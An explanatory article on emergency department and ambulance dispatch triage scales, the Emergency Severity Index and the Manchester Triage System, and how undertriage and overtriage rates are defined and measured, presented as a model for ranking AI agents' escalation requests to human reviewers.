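# Emergency triage scales and ambulance dispatch protocols as models for ranking AI agents' requests for help

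## What triage does and how its errors are counted

Triage sorts people who need help by priority before anyone has diagnosed them. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, call-takers do it on the ambulance line, and paramedics do it when they choose a hospital for an injured person. All of them try to judge acuity, which is how soon a patient needs care to avoid serious harm. They have a few minutes at most, and they know only what the patient or a bystander reports, how the patient looks or sounds, and perhaps a pulse and blood pressure.

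Sorting matters because help is scarce. *The triage performance of emergency medical dispatch prioritisation* (Binks, Wallis and Stassen, 2025) studied the public ambulance service of South Africa's Western Cape province, which had 253 ambulances for 7.21 million people, 468 fewer than the government's recommended ratio of one per 10,000 would require. When such a service ranks a caller with a heart attack too low, other callers go first and treatment starts late. When it ranks a caller with a mild stomach upset too high, an ambulance hurries to someone who could have waited, which risks a collision on the way and leaves one fewer ambulance for the next caller. Dispatch services generally regard the late ambulance as much the worse mistake and accept many unnecessary emergency journeys to avoid it. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) reviewed 18 studies of dispatch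 systems and found no agreement on an acceptable level for either kind of error.

People who run AI agents face a version of the same problem. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a mailbox or a payment system. An escalation is an agent's request that a human decide, approve or help before it goes on, today often made through a permission prompt or a question in a chat window. The person who answers escalations, the reviewer, may have dozens waiting from many agents, most about minor matters and one about deleting a database that customers depend on. Answering them in order of arrival could leave the database request waiting behind minor ones, so software could instead rank escalations by their stakes, meaning how much harm could follow if the answer is wrong, late or never comes. Like a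 triage nurse, such software would face a queue, have little information about each case, and be able to make two kinds of mistake that do different amounts of harm. Emergency medicine is a natural place to look for guidance because its researchers have measured those mistakes on very large numbers of patients.

### The terms

Undertriage means giving a case a lower priority than it turns out to need, and overtriage means giving it a higher one. To count these errors, researchers must first choose a reference standard, which is a later fact used to judge how urgent the case really was, such as an operation within the hour, a bed in intensive care, or the opinion of the ambulance crew who saw the patient.

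A reference standard lets us calculate several proportions. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that are ranked urgent. The miss rate is the share of truly urgent cases that are ranked too low, so a sensitivity of 80% means a miss rate of 20%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that are ranked non-urgent. The false alarm share is the share of cases ranked urgent that were not urgent. Medical papers usually report its complement, the positive predictive value, along with the negative predictive value, which is the share of cases ranked non-urgent that really were not urgent. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly urgent, however they were ranked.

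Most hospital scales have five levels, but these proportions are calculated from only two groups, high and low urgency. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019), which compares studies of such scales, follows a common convention and treats the top two levels as "high urgency". This convention hides some errors. A patient who needed the resuscitation team at once but was assigned to the second level, with a wait of about ten minutes, counts as correctly triaged.

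### Nobody can observe true urgency

Emergency medicine has no agreed reference standard for triage. Of the 66 studies that Zachariasse and colleagues reviewed, 47 used hospital admission, 13 used intensive care admission, 12 used death in the emergency department and nine used expert opinion. Some used length of stay, cost, or the number of tests and treatments, and most studies reported several of these.

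Hospital admission is the most common measure of whether triage was right, but it is a poor one. For *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage* (2023), Johansson, Ekwall and colleagues asked 18 Swedish experts with clinical backgrounds which outcomes should prove that a patient had needed one of the two highest priorities. The experts accepted 49 of 68 proposed outcomes. The most popular included a surgical airway, a massive blood transfusion and a diagnosis of tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest presses on the heart and lungs. The experts rejected admission to a ward most clearly, probably because many people are admitted for reasons that could wait until the next day.

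Death and intensive care admission are closer to what people mean by an emergency, but they are rare, and good treatment prevents them. In the adult studies that reported deaths in the department, Zachariasse and colleagues found an average death rate of 0.2%. Johansson and colleagues give the example of anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction. If the nurse ranks such a patient too low but someone gives adrenaline in time, the patient neither dies nor goes to intensive care, and a study that relies on those two outcomes records no error. Similarly, if a nurse correctly ranks a patient with sepsis as urgent and prompt treatment stops the decline, the ranking looks like overtriage. Counting life-saving interventions avoids part of this problem, because giving adrenaline is then recorded as evidence of an emergency, but the measure depends on what the doctors chose to do.

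Some researchers have asked a panel to combine several signs into one reference standard. The panel for *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* did this after a literature review found no existing standard that met the panel's requirements. It used vital signs, treatment in the department and where the patient went next. Nurses had not measured every vital sign in every patient, and the researchers assumed that the missing ones were normal. Johansson and colleagues have a more basic objection to using vital signs. Many triage scales already use them to set the priority, so if the reference standard uses the same cut-offs, the scale can hardly ever be wrong by that standard.

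The choice of reference standard can affect measured accuracy more than the quality of the triage does. In a Portuguese children's emergency department, *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* reports that the scale's top two levels had a sensitivity of 89% for admission to intensive care but 16% for admission to the "IMCU", the usual abbreviation for an intermediate care unit. The nurses, scale and cut-off were the same, and specificity was 94% in both cases. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled many studies of this American five-level scale and found a specificity of 70.5% for short-term death and 81.7% for intensive care admission, with sensitivity near 82% for both. Those two results come from partly different sets of hospitals, so the reference standard may not explain the whole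 gap in specificity.

Injury research has its own standard, the Injury Severity Score. Coders grade the damage in each region of the body and add the squares of the three highest grades. By convention, a total above 15 is major trauma. *Calculating trauma triage precision* (Lossius, Rehn and colleagues, 2012) applied eight definitions of major trauma to 1,384 patients at one Norwegian hospital and measured how often the trauma team had met the patients who had it. When major trauma meant a score above 15, 470 patients had it and the team had missed 23.4% of them. When it meant death within 30 days or a penetrating wound to a vital part of the body, only 132 patients had it. The miss rate fell to 12.9%, and the share of false alarms among the patients the team met rose from 66.9% to 89.4%. Swapping one anatomical score for another, or adding deaths to an anatomical score, made little difference,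 while dropping the anatomical score caused the large changes.

The score is also unreliable for patients who die quickly. Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017), in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, looked at 848 patients in Fresno, California, who were met by a full trauma team although their scores were too low to justify one. These patients counted as overtriaged, yet 13% of them died, compared with 4% of the patients counted as undertriaged. Most of those who died had arrived without signs of life or died during resuscitation, before anyone could finish the diagnosis. The score depends on a complete list of injuries, so theirs were presumably too low. In a Swedish study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, 21 of the 102 patients counted as overtriaged needed an emergency intervention.

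Studies of ambulance dispatch often check the call-taker's decision against the crew's assessment at the scene. In the Western Cape, crews sort patients into red, orange, yellow and green with the South African Triage Scale, and Binks and colleagues counted red and orange as truly urgent. This is a reasonable check because crews can examine the patient and call-takers cannot, but crews make triage errors too. *Validity and reliability of the South African Triage Scale in prehospital providers* cites a review of hospital studies that put the scale's sensitivity at 70–75% and its specificity at 91–97%. Suppose that crews perform at the middle of those ranges on 1,000 calls, of which 225 are truly urgent. They would mark 163 of the urgent patients and 47 of the others as urgent. A call-taker who made no mistakes would then appear to have caught 163 of 210 urgent cases, a sensitivity of 78%.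 If crews and call-takers tend to miss the same patients, the measured sensitivity would instead be too high.

Treatment at the scene can also make a correct dispatch look like overtriage. Binks and colleagues used the last entry in each crew's record, so a patient who was struggling to breathe when the ambulance arrived, but improved on a nebuliser, may be counted as a low-acuity case that received too urgent a response. They suggest that this explains part of the 60.5% overtriage they measured among breathing complaints.

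### One set of calls, three undertriage rates

Even with the reference standard settled, the phrase "undertriage rate" has at least three meanings, and the Western Cape data show how far apart they lie. The province's call-takers sort calls into two priorities. They rely on the caller's description, institutional policy and their own experience, and they do not follow a strict script. Binks and colleagues matched 242,576 ambulance responses, from October 2018 to September 2019, with the crews' records. Scaled down to 1,000 calls, the full counts in *Dispatch priority vs. ePCR triage* look like this:

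| | Crew found it urgent | Crew found it not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-taker gave high priority | 121 | 199 | 320 |
| Call-taker gave low priority | 104 | 576 | 680 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 22.5%. Sensitivity is 121 out of 225, or 53.7%, and specificity is 576 out of 775, or 74.3%. Call-takers missed 104 urgent calls. That number is not in dispute, but people can divide it by different totals (the percentages here come from the full counts, so the last digit can differ from a division of the rounded figures):

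| | Share of all calls | Share of calls with that priority | Share of callers at risk of that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage | 10.4% (of 1,000) | 15.3% (of 680 low-priority calls) | 46.3% (of 225 urgent calls) |
| Overtriage | 19.9% (of 1,000) | 62.3% (of 320 high-priority calls) | 25.7% (of 775 non-urgent calls) |

The most useful way to express an error rate depends on who needs it. A manager who wants to know how many mistakes of each kind to expect in a day needs the share of all calls, which is also how researchers at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care group, have reported errors in emergency departments. A dispatcher looking at the low-priority queue needs the share of its calls that are emergencies, which is 15.3%. Someone having an emergency has a 46.3% chance of being placed in that queue. Overtriage means that a crew sent out on a high-priority call will find a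 non-urgent patient 62.3% of the time, although only about a quarter of non-urgent callers got a high priority.

Binks and colleagues give 15.3% and 62.3% as their main figures. They also report a "modified undertriage" rate of 46.3%, which excludes patients who are not seriously ill. Those patients cannot be undertriaged and so, in the researchers' view, do not belong in the calculation.

The gap is wider for single complaints. *Dispatch priority vs EMS triage per incident type* lists 13,296 calls about abdominal pain, of which 177 got a high priority. Crews found 1,319 of these patients to be urgent, and call-takers had given 1,275 of them a low priority. Those 1,275 patients make up 9.7% of low-priority calls, which is below the service's average, but 96.7% of urgent patients. The overtriage figure, by contrast, makes the system look worse than it is. At 75.1%, it is among the highest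 in the study, but it represents only 133 of the more than 13,000 calls.

The two undertriage rates are reversed for unresponsive patients. Among low-priority calls for this complaint, the rate is 26.6%, one of the highest in the study, while the miss rate is 1.4%. Call-takers evidently give nearly all such calls high priority, and the few they rate as low priority carry a high risk. A service that tried to improve the complaints with the worst undertriage would choose different ones depending on which rate it used.

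### Rates that move with the base rate

Two of the three denominators depend on how many urgent cases come in. The table shows this by keeping the Western Cape sensitivity and specificity fixed and changing only the base rate. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of major trauma among injured patients in four English regions at 3.1%, a realistic low value. The 50% column is an invented extreme.

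| Base rate | 3.1% | 22.5% (Western Cape) | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage, share of all calls | 1.4% | 10.4% | 23.1% |
| Undertriage, share of low-priority calls | 2.0% | 15.3% | 38.4% |
| Undertriage, share of urgent calls | 46.3% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Overtriage, share of all calls | 24.9% | 19.9% | 12.8% |
| Overtriage, share of high-priority calls | 93.7% | 62.3% | 32.4% |
| Overtriage, share of non-urgent calls | 25.7% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

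The call-takers have the same sensitivity and specificity in every column. When emergencies are rare, most people in the low-priority queue belong there and missed emergencies are a small fraction of it, so the undertriage rate can be 2.0% even though the system misses nearly half of all emergencies. The false alarm share rises as emergencies become rarer, because more of the high-priority calls come from people without one. In practice, sensitivity and specificity do change with the mix of patients, since borderline cases are harder to judge than obvious ones. The table holds them constant to show only the arithmetic effect of how common emergencies are.

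A Swedish study shows the same effect in real patients. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* compared old and new criteria for calling out a hospital's full trauma team. Under the old criteria, 50 severely injured patients were treated without the full team. They made up 4.8% of the 1,037 patients treated without it and 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients. Under the new criteria, there were 39 such patients, who made up 7.1% of the 551 treated without the full team and 49.4% of the 79 severely injured. Undertriage thus rose by the first measure and fell by the second, though neither change was statistically significant. Much of the disagreement between the measures comes from the base rate, since 7.8% of patients were severely injured in the first period and 11.4% in the second.

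### The Cribari matrix and the 5% benchmark

The official method in trauma care, the Cribari matrix, uses one of the unstable denominators. It is a two-by-two table that crosses the Injury Severity Score with the level of trauma team that met the patient. Its undertriage rate is the number of severely injured patients without the full team, divided by all patients without the full team. Its overtriage rate is the number of full-team calls for patients without severe injuries, divided by all full-team calls. Davis and colleagues report that the American College of Surgeons introduced the matrix in its 2014 standards for trauma centres, which require a quarterly review of the cases it flags. They found no published study that had validated it.

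At Davis and colleagues' own hospital in Fresno, the undertriage rate depends on how it is calculated. Of 7,031 patients, 1,256 had severe injuries and did not get the full trauma team. The matrix gives an undertriage rate of 24%, but those patients were 55% of the 2,282 who were severely injured. A third method, which Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) lists alongside the matrix, leaves out the injury score and counts only patients who met the hospital's criteria for a trauma team but did not get one. By that kind of count, undertriage almost disappears, since staff in Fresno followed their criteria in 99% of cases. Davis and colleagues favour judging the process, and their evidence is that the 1,256 had better vital signs, fewer operations and lower mortality than the severely injured patients who got the full team. But their study covers a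 single, well-equipped centre where even patients without the full team saw a surgical resident within half an hour, a safeguard that patients taken by ambulance to the wrong hospital do not have.

Peng and Xiang (2016), in *Trauma Undertriage and Overtriage Rates*, asked whether the field was using the wrong formulas and proposed dividing each type of error by the number of patients at risk of it. Some later researchers have done so, while others combine this method with the existing formulas. Lossius and colleagues divided missed patients by all major trauma patients, but divided false alarms by all team calls. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, from the same Norwegian hospital, explains the reason for using team calls. The hospital treats about 3,400 people a year for minor injuries that would never be considered for a trauma team, and counting them all as correct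 decisions would make overtriage look negligible.

The best-known target in the field, undertriage below 5%, has the same ambiguity. Davis and colleagues trace it to the College's 2006 standards, where it referred to the share of major trauma patients who end up in hospitals that are not trauma centres. Fuller and colleagues therefore state the target as 95% sensitivity. The 2014 standards kept the number and put the matrix beside it. Under the matrix, a hospital can meet the 5% target while missing half of its severely injured patients, as the Swedish hospitals did under their old criteria. Binks and colleagues compare the Western Cape's 15.3% with the same 5%, but warn that nobody has validated the target outside trauma care in richer countries. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* reports undertriage in nearly a quarter of the children with major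 trauma who reached the centre. It cautions against comparing this figure directly with the 5% benchmark, because the two rates are calculated over different populations.

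## The Emergency Severity Index: danger first, then expected resources

The Emergency Severity Index ranks emergency department patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in 1998, and two university hospitals started using it a year later. The Emergency Nurses Association has owned the scale since 2019. Its *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out version 5, the current version, and reports that 94% of American emergency departments use the scale. The association intends it for nurses experienced in both emergency care and triage. They first look for patients in danger, then sort the others by how much of the department's resources each will probably need.

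### The four steps

The nurse takes the steps in a fixed order. At step A, the nurse decides whether the patient needs a life-saving intervention now, such as help with breathing, an electric shock to the heart, a blood transfusion, or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. If so, the patient is level 1. Urgent tests do not count as life-saving interventions, so needing an immediate brain scan does not make a stable stroke patient level 1. The likely outcome does not count either, so someone unconscious from low blood sugar is level 1 even if treatment will probably work and the patient will go home the same day.

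At step B, the nurse assigns level 2 if the situation is high-risk, if the patient is newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or if the patient is in severe pain or distress. A situation is high-risk if the patient could easily get worse or has symptoms of a condition that needs quick treatment. The handbook's examples include chest pain that suggests a heart attack, signs of a stroke, fever during chemotherapy, active suicidal intent, and a health worker's needle-stick injury, for which preventive treatment has to start soon.

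Nurses often misread the pain criterion, according to the Emergency Nurses Association. A pain score of 7 or more out of 10 requires the nurse to consider level 2, but not to assign it. A patient with an injured limb, good circulation and a pain score of 10 can have ice and painkillers at the triage desk and then wait. A patient with the same score from a kidney stone, cancer or a sickle cell crisis should get level 2.

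Patients who reach step C are presumed stable. The nurse now predicts how many types of resource the department will use before a doctor can decide to admit, transfer or discharge them. Two or more types make the patient level 3, one makes level 4 and none makes level 5. The definition of a resource is narrow:

| Counts as a resource | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of blood or urine | Bedside tests |
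| Electrocardiogram, X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, angiography | History and physical examination |
| Fluids into a vein | A capped line left in a vein |
| Medicine by vein, injection or nebuliser | Tablets, tetanus vaccination, repeat prescriptions |
| Specialist consultation | Phone call to the patient's own doctor |
| Simple procedure such as stitches (one resource); complex procedure such as sedation (two) | Dressings, crutches, splints, slings |

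Nurses count types and not individual tests. Three different blood tests are one resource, while one blood test and a chest X-ray are two.

At step D, the nurse measures a full set of vital signs in every patient who has got this far and reconsiders the level if any sign is in the danger zone. For adults, the limits are a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a respiratory rate above 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Children have higher limits for heart and respiratory rate, up to 190 and 60 in the first month of life. The change is usually from level 3 to level 2, but it can be larger. For example, an alert older patient who complains only of dizziness becomes level 1 if their heart rate is 32.

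The Emergency Nurses Association supports this step with an Iranian study of 551 patients whom nurses had moved from level 3 to level 2. Of these patients, 97.8% had a raised heart or respiratory rate. This is weak support because a raised rate is the algorithm's criterion for moving a patient up, so the figure does not show how many of the 551 were in danger.

### Some patients, worked through

A healthy 19-year-old comes in with a sore throat and normal vital signs. The patient meets none of the criteria at step A or B. The nurse expects a throat swab, which is one laboratory test, so the patient is level 4. In a department whose doctors do not routinely take swabs, the same patient is level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association accepts both ratings, although it also holds that a patient should need the same general resources in any department.

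A 57-year-old has been coughing for several days and had a fever last night. This could be a viral illness or pneumonia, and a nurse might well expect blood tests and a chest X-ray, which would put the patient at level 3. The nurse then measures 26 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 90% and a heart rate of exactly 100. The heart rate is within its limit, but the breathing rate and oxygen saturation are not, so the nurse should move the patient to level 2.

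Crossing a limit does not always change a patient's level. A 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation starts at level 3 because she will need blood tests, fluids and a scan. Her heart rate of 102 is over the limit, but her other vital signs are normal, and she stays at level 3.

In one handbook case, a 72-year-old woman with advanced lung disease has an infected cat bite. She needs blood tests and intravenous antibiotics, which again makes level 3. Her heart rate is 105, her respiratory rate is 24 and her oxygen saturation is 91%, all beyond the limits. The bite could be turning into sepsis, and the steroid she inhales every day may dampen her response to infection. Her lung disease would explain the low oxygen, which is normal for her, and might seem to explain the other two readings, but the handbook assigns her level 2 because of the risk of sepsis. At step D, the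 nurse has to interpret the vital signs in light of the patient's history and medicines.

### Two measures on one scale

The index ranks patients by danger in levels 1 and 2 and by expected workload in levels 3 to 5, assuming that steps A and B have already identified everyone in danger. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester systems, it sets no maximum wait for any level. Wandl and colleagues attribute a ten-minute limit for level 2 to the scale's handbook, but version 5 has no such limit.

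Most people who come to an emergency department are not about to collapse, so a scale of danger alone would leave them in one large group. The Emergency Severity Index divides them by the resources they are expected to need. Experienced nurses can often predict which tests a patient will need, and many departments use that prediction to send patients who need little to a separate fast-track area. Including expected resources also seems to keep very sick patients out of the lowest level, since someone who needs no tests is seldom dying. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a comparison in which in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category was 0.8% for the Emergency Severity Index, 6.3% for the Manchester system and 12.4% for a Dutch scale. It is very unlikely that one in eight of all the patients a department ranks least urgent would die, so the percentages probably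 describe a narrower group. Only the order of the three scales is very informative.

The lower levels rank patients by expected resources rather than by risk. A stable patient who needs blood tests and a scan ranks above a stable patient who needs one X-ray, although neither is in evident danger and the X-ray would take less time. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so workload and danger are partly related, but doctors also differ a great deal in how many tests they order. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found twofold differences between emergency physicians.

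The scale works worst for level 3, which combines stable patients who are expected to need a lot of care with many of the patients whose danger the nurse missed at step B. *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage*, in the American College of Emergency Physicians' magazine ACEP Now, reports that 50–70% of all patients are in level 3 and that they wait a long time, while departments often treat low-acuity patients quickly in a separate stream. A level 4 patient with a sore throat can therefore see a doctor before a level 3 patient with abdominal pain. This order is sensible if the pain is harmless, but the scale gives no further help in telling whether it is.

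### Why "should not wait" disappeared

Earlier versions described level 2 patients as people who should not wait. The Emergency Nurses Association still believes this, but it removed the phrase from version 5, along with two questions from step B, because nurses in crowded departments had begun to set the level by the number of free beds and staff instead of the patient's physical state. The phrase encouraged this because a nurse with a high-risk patient and no free bed knew that the patient would wait, and if level 2 meant "should not wait", level 3 looked more accurate.

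The association also describes colleagues who question a level, or press the triage nurse to lower it, because the department is full, and it calls this dangerous. It tells nurses not to choose a level to improve a hospital's statistics, such as the time from arrival to an electrocardiogram.

Under version 5, a patient's level should reflect their current risk, regardless of conditions in the department. If 15 high-risk patients arrive when five beds are free, all 15 should be level 2. If the nurse gives ten of them level 3, the queue looks manageable, but those ten join the large group of stable patients, where nobody is looking for them in particular. The hospital also loses its clearest evidence that it needs more staff. The Emergency Nurses Association suggests using the levels for this purpose, and managers who do so should look at the percentage of patients in each level. An average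 would not be meaningful, because the numbers 1 to 5 give an order and not equal steps.

The rule has a drawback when a department is full. If 15 patients are at level 2, the scale does not rank them, so the nurse must decide on other grounds who gets the next bed.

### How often nurses choose the right level

The association's handbook cites research in which nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time, and another study that put their accuracy at step B at about 43%. The 43% comes from work on software meant to improve on nurses' choices, so a second source would be useful. Sax and colleagues found that earlier estimates of mistriage (undertriage and overtriage combined) ranged from 12% to 45%, depending on how researchers defined it. Most of the studies behind those estimates were small and relied on experts who reread records or judged invented cases.

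Sax and colleagues wanted a measure that a computer could apply to every visit. They used records of adult visits from 2016 to 2020 at 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California, all using version 4 of the index. They excluded patients who went home before a clinician saw them or against medical advice, and records with missing triage levels or times. The final sample had 5,315,176 visits.

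Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses on the team drew up the definitions, using a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements in rounds until they broadly agree. They listed events that an electronic record reliably contains and sorted them into four grades. Grade 1 covers life-saving measures within an hour of arrival, including a breathing tube, a transfusion, certain critical drugs and admission to intensive care, as well as death in the department. Grade 2 covers the same measures after the first hour, plus a second list of drugs and some less drastic support such as a breathing mask. Grades 3 and 4 are less critical. The software then took the most critical event of each visit, counted the resources used, and compared both with the level that the nurse had assigned:

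| Level assigned | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two resources and no grade 1 or 2 event |
| 2 | A grade 1 event | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | A grade 1 or 2 event | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | More than one resource, any graded event, or hospital admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, any graded event, or hospital admission | Not possible |

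The team adjusted the software on more than 400 records until it captured over 95% of the relevant events. The eight clinicians who had written the definitions then worked in pairs to judge another 200 records without seeing the software's classifications, and they agreed with the software in 96% of cases. This is good evidence that the software does what they intended, but much weaker evidence that other experts would have written similar definitions.

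### What the adult study found

By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. They put 61.4% of all patients in level 3 and 18.1% in level 1 or 2. Nurses had placed 65.9% of patients with a grade 1 or 2 event in level 1 or 2, a figure the study reports as sensitivity. About a third of the patients who needed such an intervention were therefore in levels 3 to 5, including stroke patients in level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs and patients in level 3 who were in septic shock.

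The 3.3% is a share of all visits, while the third that nurses missed is a share of the urgent ones. Sensitivity, specificity (83.4%) and the number of patients in each level together imply that about 160,000 visits, 3% of the total, involved a grade 1 or 2 event, and that nurses missed roughly 55,000 of them. Other research also finds that the scale misses many urgent patients. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* gives an undertriage rate of 20–30% among high-acuity patients. Wandl and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 82% for death and intensive care, but individual studies of death ranged from 46% to 100%.

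Nurses did better with the sickest patients. Of the roughly 28,400 patients with a grade 1 event, they put 14.1% in levels 3 to 5, so nearly all of the missed third had a grade 2 event. They put another 46.8% in level 2 when, by the study's definitions, these patients belonged in level 1. The 65.9% figure does not reflect this error because it combines levels 1 and 2.

Some of those misses are debatable. About a fifth of the undertriage that Sax and colleagues consider clinically meaningful comes from 11,984 visits in which a level 3 patient received a concentrated sugar solution, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Some probably arrived with low blood sugar that nobody measured. Others may have been fine at triage and become ill after hours in the waiting room without food, which would not be a ranking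 error. The researchers suggest level 2 for such patients so that staff check their blood sugar and feed them in time.

### What the mistriage algorithm cannot see

The 28.9% overtriage figure mostly measures how well nurses predict workload. A patient in level 2 counts as overtriaged only if the department used fewer than two resources. If a nurse gives level 2 to a patient with harmless stomach pain who then has blood tests and a scan, the software records a correct decision. A measure of danger gives a quite different result, since nearly nine in ten of the 963,046 patients in levels 1 and 2 had no grade 1 or 2 event. Nurses were not necessarily wrong about them, because level 2 is for risk, and many people whose chest pain suggests a heart attack turn out not to be having one.

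The software can also count a nurse's correct decision as an error. A health worker with a needle-stick injury belongs in level 2, but a blood test and preventive tablets count as only one resource, so the software classifies the visit as overtriage. Pain, confusion and distress, which make up much of step B, are hard to find in electronic data, and pain was one reason reviewers sometimes disagreed with the software. Sax and colleagues also could not count stitches, urinary catheters or specialist consultations, because Kaiser's records did not list them consistently. A patient who had an X-ray and stitches used two resources under the handbook's rules but only one under the software's, so the software counts a correct level 3 as an error.

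Other limits bias the results the opposite way or in an unknown direction. A doctor who sees "level 3" may order more tests because of it, and those tests then make the level look right. The software cannot distinguish patients who were already very ill at triage from those who became very ill two hours later. The researchers also excluded people who left before seeing a clinician, so their figures omit anyone who left because of a low ranking.

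Sax and colleagues tried to set aside the trivial errors. They call overtriage meaningful when a patient in level 2 or 3 used no resources, which happened in about a quarter of overtriaged visits and 7% of all visits. Meaningful undertriage, mostly a grade 1 or 2 event in a patient ranked level 3 or 4, occurred in 1.1% of all visits. Error rates differed between hospitals by a factor of three for undertriage and two and a half for overtriage. They also differed between groups of patients.

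### Children

*Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied similar definitions to 1,016,816 children's visits in the same 21 departments over the same years. Nurses chose the right level in 34.1% of them, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%.

Most of this overtriage must again concern workload. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that nurses gave more than 90% of the children a middle or low level. If that means levels 3 to 5, then at least 48 of the 58.5 percentage points come from children in levels 3 and 4 who needed fewer tests than the nurse had predicted. For example, a nurse may expect a feverish toddler to need blood tests and fluids, but the child goes home after an examination and some advice. The undertriage rate is less certain. Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage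 children* describes a later paper on more than a million children's visits in the same departments and years. It gives the same 58.5% for overtriage but only 4.3% for undertriage, which suggests that the researchers had changed their definition of undertriage.

The resource criterion fits mental health especially badly. *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, on the emergency medicine teaching website ALiEM, summarises a study of 74,564 behavioural health visits by children. Nurses put 83.5% of the visits in level 2, and the researchers counted 57% of all visits as overtriaged. But the Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to give level 2 to any patient who is suicidal, psychotic or violent. Such a child may mainly need a safe room and someone to keep watch, neither of which is on the list of resources. The researchers based their classification partly on resource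 use, so nurses were probably following the association's instructions in some of the visits counted as overtriaged.

### Evidence on version 5

None of the large Kaiser studies tested version 5, the current version. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (2025), which applied the same definitions to heart attacks, torn aortas and bleeding around the brain, used visits from 2016 to 2020. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) used visits from 2011 to 2019. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of version 5 on a comparable scale.

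The scale has not changed in the meantime. The Emergency Nurses Association's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) contains two rounds of changes, both from 2023, covering wording, trademarks and one label in a chart. The association describes the version 5 algorithm as fundamentally unchanged from version 4, so the Kaiser results are probably still a fair guide to how well nurses predict resources. They are a poorer guide to steps B and D, where version 5 dropped the language about waiting and put more weight on abnormal vital signs to catch patients nurses had been leaving in level 3.

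## The Manchester Triage System and scales that set a maximum wait

Unlike the Emergency Severity Index, the Manchester Triage System sets a maximum wait for every level. A group of senior emergency doctors and nurses in Manchester began work on it in November 1994, when neighbouring departments used different names, colours and times for their triage levels. According to the review *Manchester Triage System*, the group meant it only for the city, but at least 90% of emergency departments in the United Kingdom later adopted it, and it is now among the most widely used systems in Europe.

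The group first had to decide what a triage nurse should produce. The system's manual, *Emergency Triage* (Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle, 2006), gives the options as a diagnosis, a decision on where the patient should go, and a clinical priority. The group chose priority because the encounter is too short for an accurate diagnosis, and because a diagnosis would not determine the priority. For example, two people with sprained ankles should get different priorities if one is in severe pain and the other has none.

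### Flowcharts and discriminators

The nurse starts by choosing one of about 50 flowcharts, each for a common complaint such as "Headache", "Wounds" or "Shortness of breath in adults". Each chart lists signs and symptoms, called discriminators, in order of urgency. Some discriminators apply to only a few complaints. The general ones recur across charts, and NEJM Clinician groups them under six headings: threat to life, pain, bleeding, how suddenly the problem began, level of consciousness, and temperature.

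The nurse works down the chart from the top. If a discriminator is present, or the nurse cannot rule it out, the nurse assigns the patient that discriminator's level and stops. A discriminator leads to the same level on every chart, so two nurses who choose different charts for the same patient are less likely to assign different levels. Their levels may still differ, because one chart may include a specific discriminator that the other lacks.

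The five levels and their maximum waits are red (immediate, no wait), orange (very urgent, 10 minutes), yellow (urgent, 60 minutes), green (standard, 120 minutes) and blue (non-urgent, 240 minutes). The wait ends when the patient first meets the clinician who will treat them. Zachariasse and colleagues, including the chair of the Manchester Triage Group, gave the same limits in 2019, when the manual was in its third edition. The publisher updated the third edition of *Emergency Triage* to version 3.8 in 2023 and announced a fourth, *Emergency Triage* (2026), for about 24 September.

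Patient Safety Learning's *Manchester Triage System* (2021) relays a warning from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine about old versions of the scale, which contained outdated priorities for sepsis. The College had seen several incident reports suggesting that some organisations were still using them.

### A patient with chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had an uncomfortable pressure in the middle of his chest for 40 minutes. The nurse picks the "Chest pain" chart, where the red discriminators are a blocked or threatened airway, inadequate breathing and shock. The man talks in full sentences and his skin is warm and dry, so the nurse rules out all three.

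The orange discriminators include severe pain, an abnormal pulse, sudden shortness of breath and "cardiac pain", which typically means a heavy or gripping pain in the centre of the chest that may spread to the left arm or neck. The patient rates his pain at 5 out of 10, his pulse is regular and he is breathing comfortably. His left arm aches, but he blames an old shoulder injury. The nurse cannot tell whether he is right, so cardiac pain remains possible. The nurse therefore assigns him to orange, which means a clinician should see him within ten minutes.

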